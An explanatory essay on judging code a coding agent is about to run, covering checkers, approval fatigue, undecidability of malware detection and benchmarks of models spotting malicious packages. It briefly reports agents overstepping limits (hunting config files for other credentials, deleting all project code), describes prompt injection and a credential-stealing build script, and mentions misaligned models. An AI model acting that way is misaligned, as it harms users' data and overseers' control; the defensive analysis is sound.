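# Judging the intent of code an agent is about to run itself

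## An agent about to run code: who wrote it and who can check it

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and changing files and running commands on a computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. When a user asks for something (fix this failing test, set up this project), the agent does it by running a series of pieces of code, usually with the same rights on the machine as the user. These include code written by strangers and code the agent has just written itself. Before each run, someone or something has to judge whether the code serves the user or will delete, leak or change things the user wanted left alone.

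Many developers now face this problem. In Stack Overflow surveys, 31% of developers reported using AI agents in 2025, and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026 (cited in Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

### The loop, and where the judgement falls

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the core of Codex, and other coding agents work in much the same way. The user's request goes into a prompt with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command (a line of text that tells the operating system what to do). An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, carries out the tool call and adds the output to the prompt. The cycle repeats with the longer prompt until the model produces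 a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Suppose the user asks why a project no longer builds. The model proposes to run the build, the harness runs it, and the model reads an error about a missing library. The model then proposes to install the library, reads the result, and proposes to run the build again. Each proposal is an action, whether it is a command, a script or some other tool call. The model working on the user's task is the acting agent.

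The acting agent only writes commands, and the harness runs them. Each command should be judged before the harness runs it, because reading the result afterwards is often too late. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Where it was possible to tell whether the user got the data back, 40% of cases involved a permanent loss. A leaked password is worse still, because a backup can't make it secret again.

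Harnesses raise the question of intent for only some actions, because mechanical guardrails come first. Zhong and colleagues describe three: fixed rules for the harness's own file tools, filters that compare the text of a shell command with a list of patterns, and sandboxes, which isolate running code to limit what it can reach. In OpenAI's own use of Codex, the sandbox sets the technical boundary and a separate approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask (OpenAI, 2026). All three guardrails have gaps. For example, a filter that blocks the standard delete command doesn't stop a line of Python from deleting the same file, and a sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it. But they reduce the actions that need judgement mostly to shell commands that no rule settles and requests to reach something outside the boundary.

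### Where the code comes from

The most familiar source is the user's own project, where tests, build scripts and configuration files can all run commands. The user may not have written this code, because people often copy a project from a public site and ask an agent to get it working. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes a mode in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. The post lists running code cloned from outside repositories among the actions to block by default.

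Another source is installed packages, which are libraries that other people publish in registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Agents increasingly pick these packages without help. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) covers 117,062 package changes in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories, drawn from 33,596 sets of changes by agents and 6,618 by people. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with an already published vulnerability 2.46% of the time, more often than people did. These results show that agents are deciding whose code will run, but they don't measure how often agents choose malicious packages, because vulnerabilities are normally accidental.

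A package can also run code before anybody uses it. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs the Rust language's standard build command on a project with a malicious dependency. The dependency's build script quietly reads the user's SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines) and changes the user's shell configuration. A person approving the action would see only the build command.

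Agents also download scripts, sometimes with a single command that runs the script before anyone can read it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code blocks this by default but lets the agent install packages that the project's manifest already names. The two cases differ in who vouched for the code. A manifest entry is some evidence that the project already relied on the package, but not that the package is safe.

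Finally, scripts that the agent wrote itself may be less safe than they look. Under Claude Code's defaults, most edits inside the project folder go through without review, so nobody may look at what a script does until the agent is about to run it. By then the action can be as short as `python3 setup.py`, the command Zhong and colleagues use to show how a routine-looking line can authorise arbitrary code. A web page or file that the agent read may also have influenced what it wrote.

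In practice, a single action can run code from several sources. Running a project's test suite, for example, can execute the project's tests, a dozen packages and the agent's latest edits.

### How a run can harm the user

A malicious author may have put a harmful function in the code. The acting agent may then competently do exactly what the user asked and still hand over the user's keys.

The other reasons lie in what the agent chose to do, and Anthropic lists four. The first is overreach, which it calls overeager behaviour. The agent understands the goal and tries to help, but does more than the user permitted. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. This looks like decent problem-solving that went further than the user would have allowed, and nothing about it is hostile.

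An agent can also make an honest mistake about the facts, such as taking a shared database for a test copy. Zhong and colleagues found a report of an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, which that character stands for in a shell.

Another cause is prompt injection, which is text planted in a file, page or tool result that the agent takes for an instruction. The agent loop makes this possible because it puts everything the agent reads into the same prompt as the user's request. The last cause Anthropic lists is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. In March 2026 the company wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every release for it.

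Zhong and colleagues offer the nearest thing to a count of how common each is, though their labels can overlap. In 130 of their 290 reports the model took a wrong action, and in 50 of those it had understood the task but widened it. One user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. Prompt injection was involved in 21 reports. These counts probably shouldn't be read as frequencies, because people report the disasters they notice.

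Silent theft of credentials mostly becomes public when a security researcher demonstrates it, so the count probably understates how common injection and malicious code are relative to accidental deletion.

Each cause also requires different evidence to detect. An author's malice can be seen only in the code, if at all. Recognizing overreach requires comparing the action with the user's request, and recognizing a mistake requires knowing the facts about the machine. A judge who sees only one of these can be excellent at catching one kind of harm and still miss another.

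### Four possible judges

The acting agent can judge its own proposal in the conversation where it made it. It has the fullest view of the task, but it has also read any planted text and has already settled on the action.

The same model can judge the action in a fresh conversation, where the action appears as text to assess. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this contrast in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They kept the model and the action fixed and changed only whether the conversation presented the action as the model's own, so any difference in the verdict comes from the framing.

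A checker is a separate model call that allows or blocks an action before it runs. It can use the acting agent's model or a different one, perhaps one that is cheaper or has narrower instructions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, write that OpenAI separates the roles because training pushes the main agent to complete the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle, while a checker only decides whether to approve the action. This argument for the design still needs measurements to support it.

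The fourth judge is a person, normally the user, who knows better than any model what the request meant. Products tend to give that person little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most of their approval prompts show the raw command on a single line.

### Counting a judge's errors

A judge can let a harmful action through or stop an acceptable one. "Harmful" here includes actions the user did not permit.

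- Miss rate = harmful actions the judge allows ÷ all harmful actions
- False-block rate = acceptable actions the judge blocks ÷ all acceptable actions

Take a judge that sees 100 harmful actions and 1,000 acceptable ones:

| | Judge blocks | Judge allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is 12 ÷ 100, or 12%, and the false-block rate is 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3%. Neither rate means much alone, because a judge that blocks everything would never miss but would be unusable.

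Studies often use other measures of the same behaviour. Recall is the share of harmful actions that the judge blocks, or one minus the miss rate, here 88%. Precision is the share of blocked actions that are harmful, here 88 ÷ 118, or about 75%. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of all judged code that is harmful. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here about 0.81. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to judges that give a risk score. It is the probability that a random harmful action scores higher than a random acceptable one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

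Khullar and colleagues had models rate the correctness of their own code, and used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. The AUROC was 0.99 when models rated the code in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in a later turn of the same conversation and 0.89 within the same response.

### Why the decision has moved to models

For most of the short history of coding agents, the user judged whether the agent's code should run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts concern safe commands, which a careful reader would also approve. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, but people can reject a plan over taste.

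An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also got worse with practice, blocking about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of the gap may come from the setting, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, and the comparison leaves out false blocks. Still, only a very large correction would make the human figure look good.

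Wu and colleagues, who don't sell such a product, surveyed 203 developers and found a similar habit. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly different from the rest. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general. Fatigue is one plausible explanation, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds habit and delivery pressure, so developers who repeatedly approve actions don't necessarily trust agents more over time.

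Many users stop answering prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still watching. But an interruption helps only if the user reacts before the harm is done. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of their coworkers had settings that allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a script can do.

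Vendors responded by giving the decision to checkers. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026, and Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code that August. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan, though the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tests the checkers in Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code.

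## Why the code alone does not show whom it serves

Auto-review and auto mode both rely on a model's verdict about a proposed action. It is tempting to think that a good verdict only takes a careful enough reading of the code. But the judge has to answer three questions, and the code can settle at most one of them:

- What will the code do when it runs on this machine?
- Whose data or systems will it affect?
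- Did the user permit that?

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) divides the problem similarly, into four questions: who issued the command, whether the agent's overall task is legitimate, whether each action serves that task, and whether information stays where it belongs. All four need an answer at every step, because an action can pass three and fail badly on the other. The paper also claims that authorization depends on an action's context, not its content. That goes a little too far, since a judge who misreads what a command does can't tell whether anyone permitted it. But content alone is certainly not enough, as a very small script can show.

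### One script, three verdicts

Suppose an agent is about to run a two-line script, and a checker has to allow or block it. The first line packs the user's work folder into a compressed file, and the second uploads that file to an address at a large commercial storage provider. The address is a random-looking string, so it doesn't show who rents the space.

Suppose the user wrote "back up my work folder to my storage account before you change anything", and the address belongs to that account. The user asked for the upload and the data stays under the user's control, so the checker should allow it. A false block would do some harm, because the agent might then edit files that have no backup.

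Now suppose the script came inside a package that the agent installed to draw charts, and the package's author rents the storage space. The folder holds client contracts and a file of passwords. The user asked for charts and doesn't know about the upload. The upload would be theft, and the checker should block it.

Or suppose nobody is hostile. A program keeps crashing, and the user has told the agent to send the crash log to the program's maintainers. The log is in the work folder, so the agent writes a script that would upload the whole folder to a space the maintainers can read. This is overreach, because the user permitted sharing only the log. The checker should block the script, and the agent can then propose sending the log alone.

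In all three cases, the same two lines pack a folder and upload it, and a competent reader can see that. The cases differ in who controls the address, where the script came from and what the user said. None of that is in the script, so even a more skilled reader could not tell the cases apart from the code alone. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set built on this principle, which holds each operation fixed and changes only the evidence that someone had permitted it.

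Computer security had this problem long before coding agents existed. Bishop (1991), in *An Overview of Computer Viruses in a Research Environment*, explained that a malicious program runs with the rights of the user who starts it, and that an operating system can't tell which of the program's actions the user intended. The system can check whether this account may read the folder, but the account has that permission in all three cases.

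One response is to attach rules to purposes as well as actions. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) organizes its policies first by function and then by the user's intent, because the same function can need different rules for different requests. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) describes a system that writes a new policy for each task. The policy lists the actions that suit the task and forbids the rest, and ordinary software enforces it. For the backup request, such a policy might allow an upload only to the user's own account.

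### No checker can predict every program

An agent can't always tell even what the code will do. The upload script is easy to read, but a package can run to thousands of lines, and it is mathematically impossible for any checker to work out what every program will do.

The broadest version comes from Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. Take any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem says that no general method can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has the property. "Contains the word upload" is a property of the text, and a simple search settles it. "Will at some point send the work folder to an outside address" is a property of behaviour, so no method settles it for every program. (Rice's proof concerns the sets of numbers that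 programs produce, but an upload is an output too.)

The reason goes back to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, derives the limit on virus detection from this result, and the derivation works just as well for the upload:

1. Suppose a perfect checker exists. For any program, it correctly reports whether the program will ever upload the folder.
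2. Take any program P. Build a new program that runs P with all of P's own uploads diverted to a dummy, and then uploads the folder.
3. If P stops, the new program goes on to upload the folder. If P runs forever, the upload never happens.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether P stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for every P, so the perfect checker can't exist.

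Without the diversion, P might upload the folder itself and then run forever, so we could not tell from the checker's "yes" whether P stops.

Fred Cohen, who gave the first formal account of computer viruses, took a shorter route. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The argument that no program can detect every virus then goes as follows:

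1. Suppose someone has a procedure D that reads any program and correctly decides whether it is a virus.
2. Write a program, which Cohen calls the contradictory virus, that runs D on its own text.
3. If D answers "virus", the program infects nothing. It is then not a virus, and D was wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", the program infects other programs. It is then a virus, and D was wrong again.

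D fails either way, however it works inside. A language model running on a computer is also a program, so it gets no exemption.

Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns, in *A framework for modelling trojans and computer virus infection*, object that Cohen's proof is not really about viruses. The infecting step is only a name in his program, and any other instruction could take its place, even one that sets a variable to zero. They are right, but this extends the limit to other behavior rather than weakening it. Replacing "infects other programs" with "uploads the folder" leads to the same contradiction, as one would expect from Rice's theorem.

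### What the limit leaves open

These results rule out a checker that always answers and is always right about every possible program. A checker that drops any one of those requirements can still be very useful. Rice noted that special methods will exist for particular functions, and Cohen noted that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it. Viruses that keep changing their form are harder to detect, and 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) lists the existence of undetectable viruses as the field's other classic limit.

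One option is to leave some questions unanswered. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the original undecidable question. It gave language models 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition and asked whether each program stops on all inputs. A correct answer earned up to 2 points, "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 16 or 32. Each model answered ten times per program, and its result was recorded as "unknown" unless the answers agreed. GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, behind only the competition's winning tool.

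Declining to answer helped the weaker models most. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 225 points with single answers to 2,895 when it declined on 23% of the programs, while GPT-5 declined on 3%. Accuracy fell as programs got longer, and when GPT-5 correctly said that a program could run forever, a verification tool accepted its proof only about 41% of the time. The programs are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, but both leading models date from 2025, and newer ones would presumably do better.

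A checker in a coding agent can decline only by blocking the action or asking the user. Blocking doubtful cases raises the false-block rate, and asking about them adds to the prompts that users approve without reading.

Most real programs are also easier to judge because they are nothing like Cohen's contradictory virus, which has to run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Most malicious code doesn't go that far either. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 80.3% of the 6,420 malicious package versions they collected from npm used no evasion technique. They attribute this to npm's lack of mandatory scanning before publication, so the share could fall if scanning became routine.

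A checker usually needs to know only what one command will do, with these arguments, on this machine, over the next few minutes, rather than what a program might do on every input forever. Questions about a limited number of steps can be answered by running the program for that many steps in isolation and watching. Evans adds that the halting problem is solvable in principle for real computers because their memory is finite. This doesn't help in practice, since a machine with just 16 kilobytes of memory has 2 to the power of 131,072 possible memory states.

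A more practical approach is to control the program while it runs. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a monitor that watches a program and stops forbidden steps couldn't be perfect. This seems to conflict with Cohen's argument that detecting viruses by their behaviour is also undecidable, but the two are probably talking about different tasks. Cohen's argument is about predicting whether some input will trigger the harmful behaviour, while Evans means stopping a forbidden step when the program attempts it. For example, a sandbox with no network access blocks an upload even if nobody predicted it.

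But it also stops the user's backup. The monitor needs a rule about which uploads to stop, and Evans says the real difficulty is defining malicious behaviour precisely enough to prevent the harm without also preventing useful work.

### Malicious code and code that serves the user

Guo and colleagues describe the difficulty as a gap between capability, which is what a function makes possible, and intent, which is the purpose it serves. In JavaScript, an ordinary build script and a reverse shell, which gives an outsider control of the machine, can both use the same function to run system commands. The line of code that calls the function doesn't show which of the two it is part of.

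Cohen's paper gives an early example, a virus that saves disk space. It looks for other programs, asks the user's permission, compresses them and attaches itself so that they can still run. It is a virus by Cohen's definition because it infects other programs, but it is not a Trojan horse (a program that does something unwanted under cover of something wanted) because it always asks first. It has the same ability to infect as a destructive virus.

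"Malicious" normally describes the purpose of whoever wrote the code. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) collects 182,699 records on agent skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. It labels 8,779 records malicious, and does so only where the source gives evidence of intentional malicious or unauthorized behaviour. Skills with an accidental weakness get a separate label, as do skills that could help someone do harm but aren't themselves attacks. Another 29,840 records are labelled "uncertain", more than three times the number of malicious ones. Many of these may be false alarms from automated scanners, but their number suggests that the evidence is often insufficient to establish purpose.

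*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) instead defines a malicious skill by its effect, as one whose behaviour would harm the user who installs it, the user's environment or the agent's intended operation. This definition is closer to what users care about. But the paper's detector takes only the skill and its files as input, so it has no information about what a particular user asked for.

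Whether code serves the user depends on how the code relates to the request and the permission given. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages, which may be malware, an ad blocker that the machine's owner wants, or a trade-off that the owner knowingly accepted. Thimbleby and colleagues met the same problem when they tried to define a trojan mathematically. Under their first definition, roughly, one program is a trojan of another if the two can behave differently. This relation is symmetric, so unless someone specifies what the login program is supposed to do, the real login program is as much a trojan of the fake one as the fake one is of the real one.

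Code can fail the user without being malicious, as the overreach script does, and malicious code can serve the user, as when a security analyst asks an agent to run a known virus on a sealed test machine. More often, harmless tools look like malware. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) screened 98,380 agent skills, ran the suspicious ones and confirmed 157 as malicious. The test runs flagged another 605 skills that the researchers did not confirm as malicious. Most of these were harmless tools, such as utilities for testing a system's defences and credential managers, which have to read passwords just as password-stealing malware does.

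A high malware score is therefore strong evidence against running the code, since few users would knowingly run code that harms them. A low score is less informative. It means that the author probably intended no harm, but leaves open whether this user wanted this folder sent to this address. Adding more scanners doesn't settle that question. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and Tang, 2026) found that software supply-chain scanners and prompt-injection defences each cover only half of a skill, and that no combination of them recovered the relationship between its code and its instructions.

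So the judge needs context as well as code, but an attacker may have written some of that context. *Contextual Agent Security* proposes giving only trusted context to the model that writes the policy, and argues that this works better than giving it no context and is safer than giving it all of it. In the upload example, the user's own message can grant permission, but a note inside the charting package saying that the user has agreed to uploads can't.

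## How well language models recognise malicious packages

Code is better evidence of whether a package's author hid something harmful in it than it is for other questions about intent, and researchers have tested language models on this question extensively. They mix packages that security teams have confirmed as malicious with ordinary ones and ask a model which is which. On plain code, the best systems now classify 96% to 99.5% of packages correctly. But the scores depend heavily on which files the model reads and how the prompt is set up, and they look much worse when malicious packages are as rare as they are in real registries.

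### From files to a verdict

A package arrives as a compressed archive, so a program first unpacks it and picks out files to show the model, usually just the source code in one language. Each file then goes into a prompt with instructions. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) uses about the simplest prompt possible, giving the model no examples and asking it to rate how malicious the file is and how confident it is in that rating. The cut-off for calling a file malicious is 0.5.

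Other prompts give the model more guidance. In *MalTotal*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tell it to act as a security expert and first find sensitive operations, such as running a system command or sending data, then trace where their data comes from, and then assess the likely intent before deciding. Their prompt also includes worked examples of benign, suspicious and malicious code.

A last step turns file verdicts into a package verdict. The usual rule is that a package is malicious if any one of its files is. This makes sense, since one harmful file is enough to do the damage, but false alarms add up across files. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1 harmless file in 1,000. In a package with 47 files, about the average among those that Guo and colleagues used to time npm detectors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^47, or about 5%. If the model wrongly flags 1 file in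 100, the chance is about 38%. (This treats the errors as independent. Real errors probably cluster in odd packages, which would lower both figures.)

Any file the program leaves out counts as harmless by default. In the npm comparison, 21% of the malicious packages contained no malicious JavaScript. Their whole attack was a manifest command that npm runs during installation. A model that reads only JavaScript files can't catch these packages.

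Showing a model the whole project can also cause it to miss malicious code. Zhao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 250 malicious projects, first whole and then as short excerpts containing just the malicious logic. A quarter of the whole projects didn't fit in the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), and it missed 4.1% of the rest. With excerpts, it missed 0.5%. For JavaScript, the miss rate fell from 16.3% to 2.0%.

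However, people who already knew where the malicious code was had cut those excerpts by hand, and finding that code is most of the task. When a program cut the excerpts, the gain over reading whole files was smaller, with recall rising from 91.2% to 96.9% for Python and from 86.9% to 88.9% for JavaScript. Keeping only the directly relevant lines, rather than the whole functions around them, lowered F1 from 0.94 to 0.86.

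### Thirteen models on Python packages

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually detailed test of models working without other tools. It tested 13 models on 370 malicious and 3,700 benign packages from PyPI. Twelve of the models were open, from the small Gemma-3-4B to GPT-OSS-120B, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each model was tested with five styles of prompt at two or three temperatures (a setting for how random its answers are).

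Average F1 for classifying packages simply as malicious or not ranged from 0.40 for Gemma-3-4B to 0.99 for GPT-4.1. The weaker models mostly erred by flagging benign packages as malicious. Precision fell below 0.5 in 51% of the set-ups, compared with only 1.6% for recall.

The prompt mattered about ten times as much as the temperature. Average F1 was 0.74 when the prompt gave no examples and 0.23 when it gave a few. With examples, 11 of the 13 models scored 0.22 or less, about what a judge would get by calling every file malicious. Examples normally help, and MalTotal's prompt includes them without a similar drop, so the particular examples may be the problem. When each model used the set-up that suited it best, nine of the 13 scored above 0.90, including four that made no errors.

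These verdict scores come from only 103 files, one from each of 10 malicious and 93 benign packages, because Ryan and colleagues limited the test to save money. Ten malicious files are too few to tell an excellent model from a fair one. A model that misses a quarter of all malicious files would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. A model with a false-block rate of 1% would block none of the 93 benign files about 39% of the time.

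The benign packages were also unusually short. The researchers took the shortest ones with at least 20 lines, so none had more than 260. In the collection they drew from, the median package had 288 lines and the mean was 134,148, so the test included no benign package of typical length. GPT-4.1's score of 0.99 is good evidence that it can tell small malware from small harmless programs, but weak evidence of how well it would judge a large library, where there is far more code to misread.

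### Right verdict, wrong reasons

In a separate task, the models had to identify what made a package malicious. The task used all 370 malicious packages, whose harmful lines people had labelled with 47 kinds of indicator, grouped into seven types of behaviour. The average F1 score, weighted towards common labels, was 0.69 for the type of behaviour and 0.48 for the specific indicator. The models found at least one correct indicator in 92% of answers but got the whole set right in only 0.3%.

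A single telling sign is enough for a correct verdict, so it's unsurprising that models' explanations are less accurate than their verdicts. As a result, a checker may rightly block an installation but give the user a reason that is partly made up.

The models usually missed indicators that depend on something outside the code. They missed 97% of combosquatting, where a package's name adds a word to a well-known name, and 75% of typosquatting, where it misspells one. Spotting either requires knowing which packages are popular. The models also missed 88% of decoy functions, which do something useful to hide the harmful part. A decoy that works as documented differs from a real feature only in its author's purpose.

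Ryan and colleagues conclude that models recognise code patterns but fail when detection depends on context. That is broadly right, but it doesn't easily explain why the models in their study missed 97% of cases where a program loads a module dynamically, since dynamic loading is plainly visible in the code.

The indicators that models most often reported falsely were code that runs at installation (12,109 false reports) and "payload droppers", which download something harmful (10,554). Ryan and colleagues attribute these false reports to keyword matching. An ordinary setup file or network request resembles what malware does, so the models report an attack without tracing what the code does next. Some of the apparent errors are probably mistakes in the labels. In one package, the official label pointed to a commented-out reverse shell, while the model correctly identified a live system command.

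The data don't fully support the paper's recommendation of small, cheap models, which is based on the finding that size made no reliable difference. That finding concerns indicators, and 12 models are too few to rule out a real effect (the correlation with size was positive, at 0.43). A checker needs the verdict, and GPT-4.1 was the only model that did well on it under every style of prompt.

### Eleven tools on npm packages

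The npm comparison by Guo and colleagues is much larger, with 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular benign packages. It tested 11 tools in 16 variants, of which these are a selection:

| Tool | Basis of the verdict | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | Language model shown similar known cases | 98.2% | 93.8% | 0.96 |
| GuardDog | Rules that follow data through the code | 97.0% | 89.9% | 0.93 |
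| SAP (best variant) | Machine learning on package statistics | 94.5% | 83.5% | 0.89 |
| Packj (without running code) | Any use of sensitive functions | 50.4% | 98.7% | 0.67 |
| GENIE | Strict patterns of data theft | 99.8% | 46.1% | 0.63 |
| SocketAI | Language model alone, in three rounds | 98.2% | 44.4% | 0.61 |

Guo and colleagues attribute this spread to the gap between capability and intent. Packj tests for capability by flagging any package that uses one of 56 sensitive functions, so it catches nearly all the malware but also blocks about 86% of the benign packages. GENIE requires several kinds of system data flowing to one destination as strong evidence of intent, so it misses simpler thefts. GuardDog takes a middle approach. It checks whether data flows from a sensitive source to the network, and it has a list of known legitimate installation scripts.

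The explanation also predicts which attacks are easy to catch. Averaged across the tools, the detection rate was 40% for packages that only collected data about the machine, 72% for those that only sent data out, and 85% for those that did both. There are many innocent reasons for a program to read the computer's name, but fewer for it to then send that name to a stranger. Credential theft, which looks much like an ordinary login library at work, was among the behaviours the tools caught least often.

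Older machine-learning tools did much worse on newer malware. One variant of SAP caught 87% of the malware from 2021 but 39% from 2023. Cerebro, which uses a small language model trained on sequences of behaviour, fell from 77% in 2022 to 27% in 2024–2025. Guo and colleagues found that attackers had started writing simpler code, and the average number of sensitive calls per package fell from 12.5 in 2021 to 6.8 in 2023. A short script that runs one system command looks like any other short script in the statistics that SAP measures.

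GuardDog recovered after a dip, which the researchers credit to its maintainers updating the rules. IntelGuard stayed above 91% from 2021 onward.

SocketAI's result deserves more suspicion, because the team that ran the comparison also built IntelGuard and had to rebuild SocketAI from a published description. According to *MOLOT System Card* (2026), SocketAI's creators reported 99% precision and an F1 of 0.97 on 5,115 npm packages. The rebuilt version used the same model as IntelGuard, GPT-4.1 mini, but its recall was 49 points lower than IntelGuard's.

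Guo and colleagues give three reasons for the misses: a round in which the model challenges its own suspicions, cautious scoring that stays below the cut-off, and a limit of 20 files per package. The evidence on self-criticism is mixed. When Noirot Ferrand and colleagues compared a similar three-round process with a single prompt on large npm files, the extra rounds reduced misses for two models and increased them for a third. So the 49 points show that the way a system feeds code to a model can matter enormously, but they probably overstate how badly a model does alone.

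### Giving the model known cases

The tools IntelGuard and PyGuard are both based on the idea that a model judges better with precedents to compare against. Guo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, built IntelGuard from about 8,000 web pages of security reports, of which 4,420 analysed malicious code. A model extracted code samples from these, along with the experts' reasons for calling them malicious, and security researchers audited a sample of the results.

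For a new package, IntelGuard works as follows:

1. It finds each sensitive operation and cuts out the code that leads up to it.
2. It summarises what that piece of code does.
3. It retrieves the most similar known cases, matching on both the code and the summary.
4. It asks a model whether the new piece violates the same principles as the old ones.

A package counts as malicious if any piece of it does. On 1,000 malicious and 1,000 popular benign PyPI packages, recall was 98.5% and the false-block rate was 0.5%. On npm, recall was 97.7%, somewhat better than in the later, larger comparison.

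To build the detector PyGuard, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Cutting the Gordian Knot*) ran four rule-based scanners over 18,137 PyPI packages and collected both the malicious code and the harmless code that the scanners had wrongly flagged. They translated each piece into a sequence of actions, such as "read a file, encode it, send it", and searched for sequences that separate the two groups, which yielded 304 patterns. Most of these occurred only in malicious code or only in benign code, so PyGuard classifies a package directly when one of them matches. Otherwise, it gives a language model similar cases of both kinds and uses the model's classification. On 4,757 packages held back for testing, PyGuard was 99.5% accurate, with 2 false alarms and 19 misses.

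On ordinary Python code, precedents contribute less than the headline scores suggest. GPT-4.1 alone reached 96.7% accuracy on PyGuard's test packages, and GPT-4o mini alone reached 97.0% on IntelGuard's. The main benefit of precedents there was fewer false alarms, which fell from 115 to 2 in PyGuard's case. Precedents made a far bigger difference on obfuscated code. They are also limited because somebody has to analyse an attack before a tool can retrieve it. A new variant of an old theft will resemble something in the collection, but a new kind of attack may not.

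### Newer models and unseen packages

Most of these scores come from older models tested on packages that have been public for years. A model may have read in training that a package was malicious and remembered it, but an agent can't rely on memory to judge a newly uploaded package.

PyGuard's developers tried to test for memorisation with a set of more recent packages. GPT-4.1's recall fell from 98.4% to 78.8%, while PyGuard's fell from 99.1% to 94.1%. They say the packages are from after the model's training cutoff, which they give as June 2024, but collection ended in July 2024, so some are probably older. Memorisation also can't explain the whole drop, because GuardDog, which uses fixed rules and has no training data to memorise, fell even further, from 94.4% to 68.1%. The newer malware was evidently different or harder to detect, and the test doesn't separate that effect from memorisation.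 For compiled programs, *Trident* (2026) found that rules written by Gemini models worked about as well on Windows malware from after the models' training cutoff as on older samples.

CASHEWS, written partly by employees of the security company Socket, has the most current test, with npm packages from January 2025 to July 2026. It tested GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 512 large files, each over 25,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). With a single prompt per file, all three models missed 34% to 37% of the malicious files, but Luna and DeepSeek raised no false alarms on 346 benign ones.

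Those miss rates are high in large part because the models never received many of the files. About 30% were too large to process, and the researchers counted every unread file as benign, as a real scanner in effect would. CASHEWS is a program that shrinks files before the model reads them. When the researchers used it, and gave the model only the three most suspicious parts of any file that was still too large, the model read at least part of every file. Luna's miss rate fell from 34.9% to 19.3% and DeepSeek's from 34.3% to 15.7%. All three models are inexpensive and suit scanning in bulk. A stronger model would presumably misjudge fewer of the files it reads, but it would still miss any malicious file it doesn't receive.

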